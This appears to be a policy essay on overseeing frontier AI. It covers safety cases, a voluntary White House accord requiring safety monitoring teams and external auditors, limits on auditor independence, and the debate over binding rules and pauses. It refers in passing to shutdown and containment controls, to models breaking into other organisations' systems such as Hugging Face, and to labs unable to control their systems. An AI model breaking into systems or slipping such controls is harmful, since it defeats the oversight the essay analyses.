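These are good reasons for modesty about safety cases, but an incomplete one can still be useful. Writing down that a run depends on an automatic shutdown should lead someone to ask when staff last tested it. However, people could mistake a long document for proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Sharing would help because outsiders are more likely to notice missing evidence than people who want to continue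 a run.

### The White House deadlines

The most prominent plan for outside checks in the United States is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord's promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the meeting.

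By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that the companies will also publish a plan for technical controls, covering hacking and biological risks, by that date. They have until the end of January to set minimum standards for internal controls. Board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

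The companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have little to audit against except the company's own policy. That policy could be permissive, although an auditor who understood containment might still have objected to an untested shutdown.

Everything in the accord is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

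The EU's AI Act already requires leading developers to adopt a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices match EU and Californian rules, and noted that its internal practices go beyond them. OpenAI has been rewriting its own policy since August, and in doing so it can drop any practice that the law doesn't require.

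An auditor's independence also depends on who chooses it and what it may see. OpenAI limited the questions that outside investigators could ask about the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that hires its own auditor could limit it in a similar way. In September, OpenAI supported two California bills that address this. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set rules on auditors' independence and transparency.

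### Too weak or too restrictive

OpenAI argues that voluntary commitments are not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs writes that leading labs "largely set their own rules" and calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. OpenAI also wants companies to be required to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that labs that can't control their systems should shut down, even though Nvidia sells chips to many leading labs.

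The restrictions also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Defenders such as the Hugging Face team had already lost time to other models' filters. Within OpenAI, the stricter rules delayed research and added substantial monitoring costs. These problems are easier to see than the attacks the rules prevent, so pressure to relax the rules will probably grow during any long period without an incident.

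Pausing also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. The plan does not specify the levels or how a company would pass the checks. It would reduce the disadvantage of pausing, but rivals that agree to slow down can face legal challenges under competition law. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call, and their statements helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

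A law that applied to every leading developer would largely avoid both problems, since no company would have to stop alone or make a private deal with its rivals. But Lehane wants such a law to cover only the few labs with the most capable systems, and opposes using it to restrict open-weight models in general. The law would then not cover most open-weight developers, even though the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models in hacking skill.
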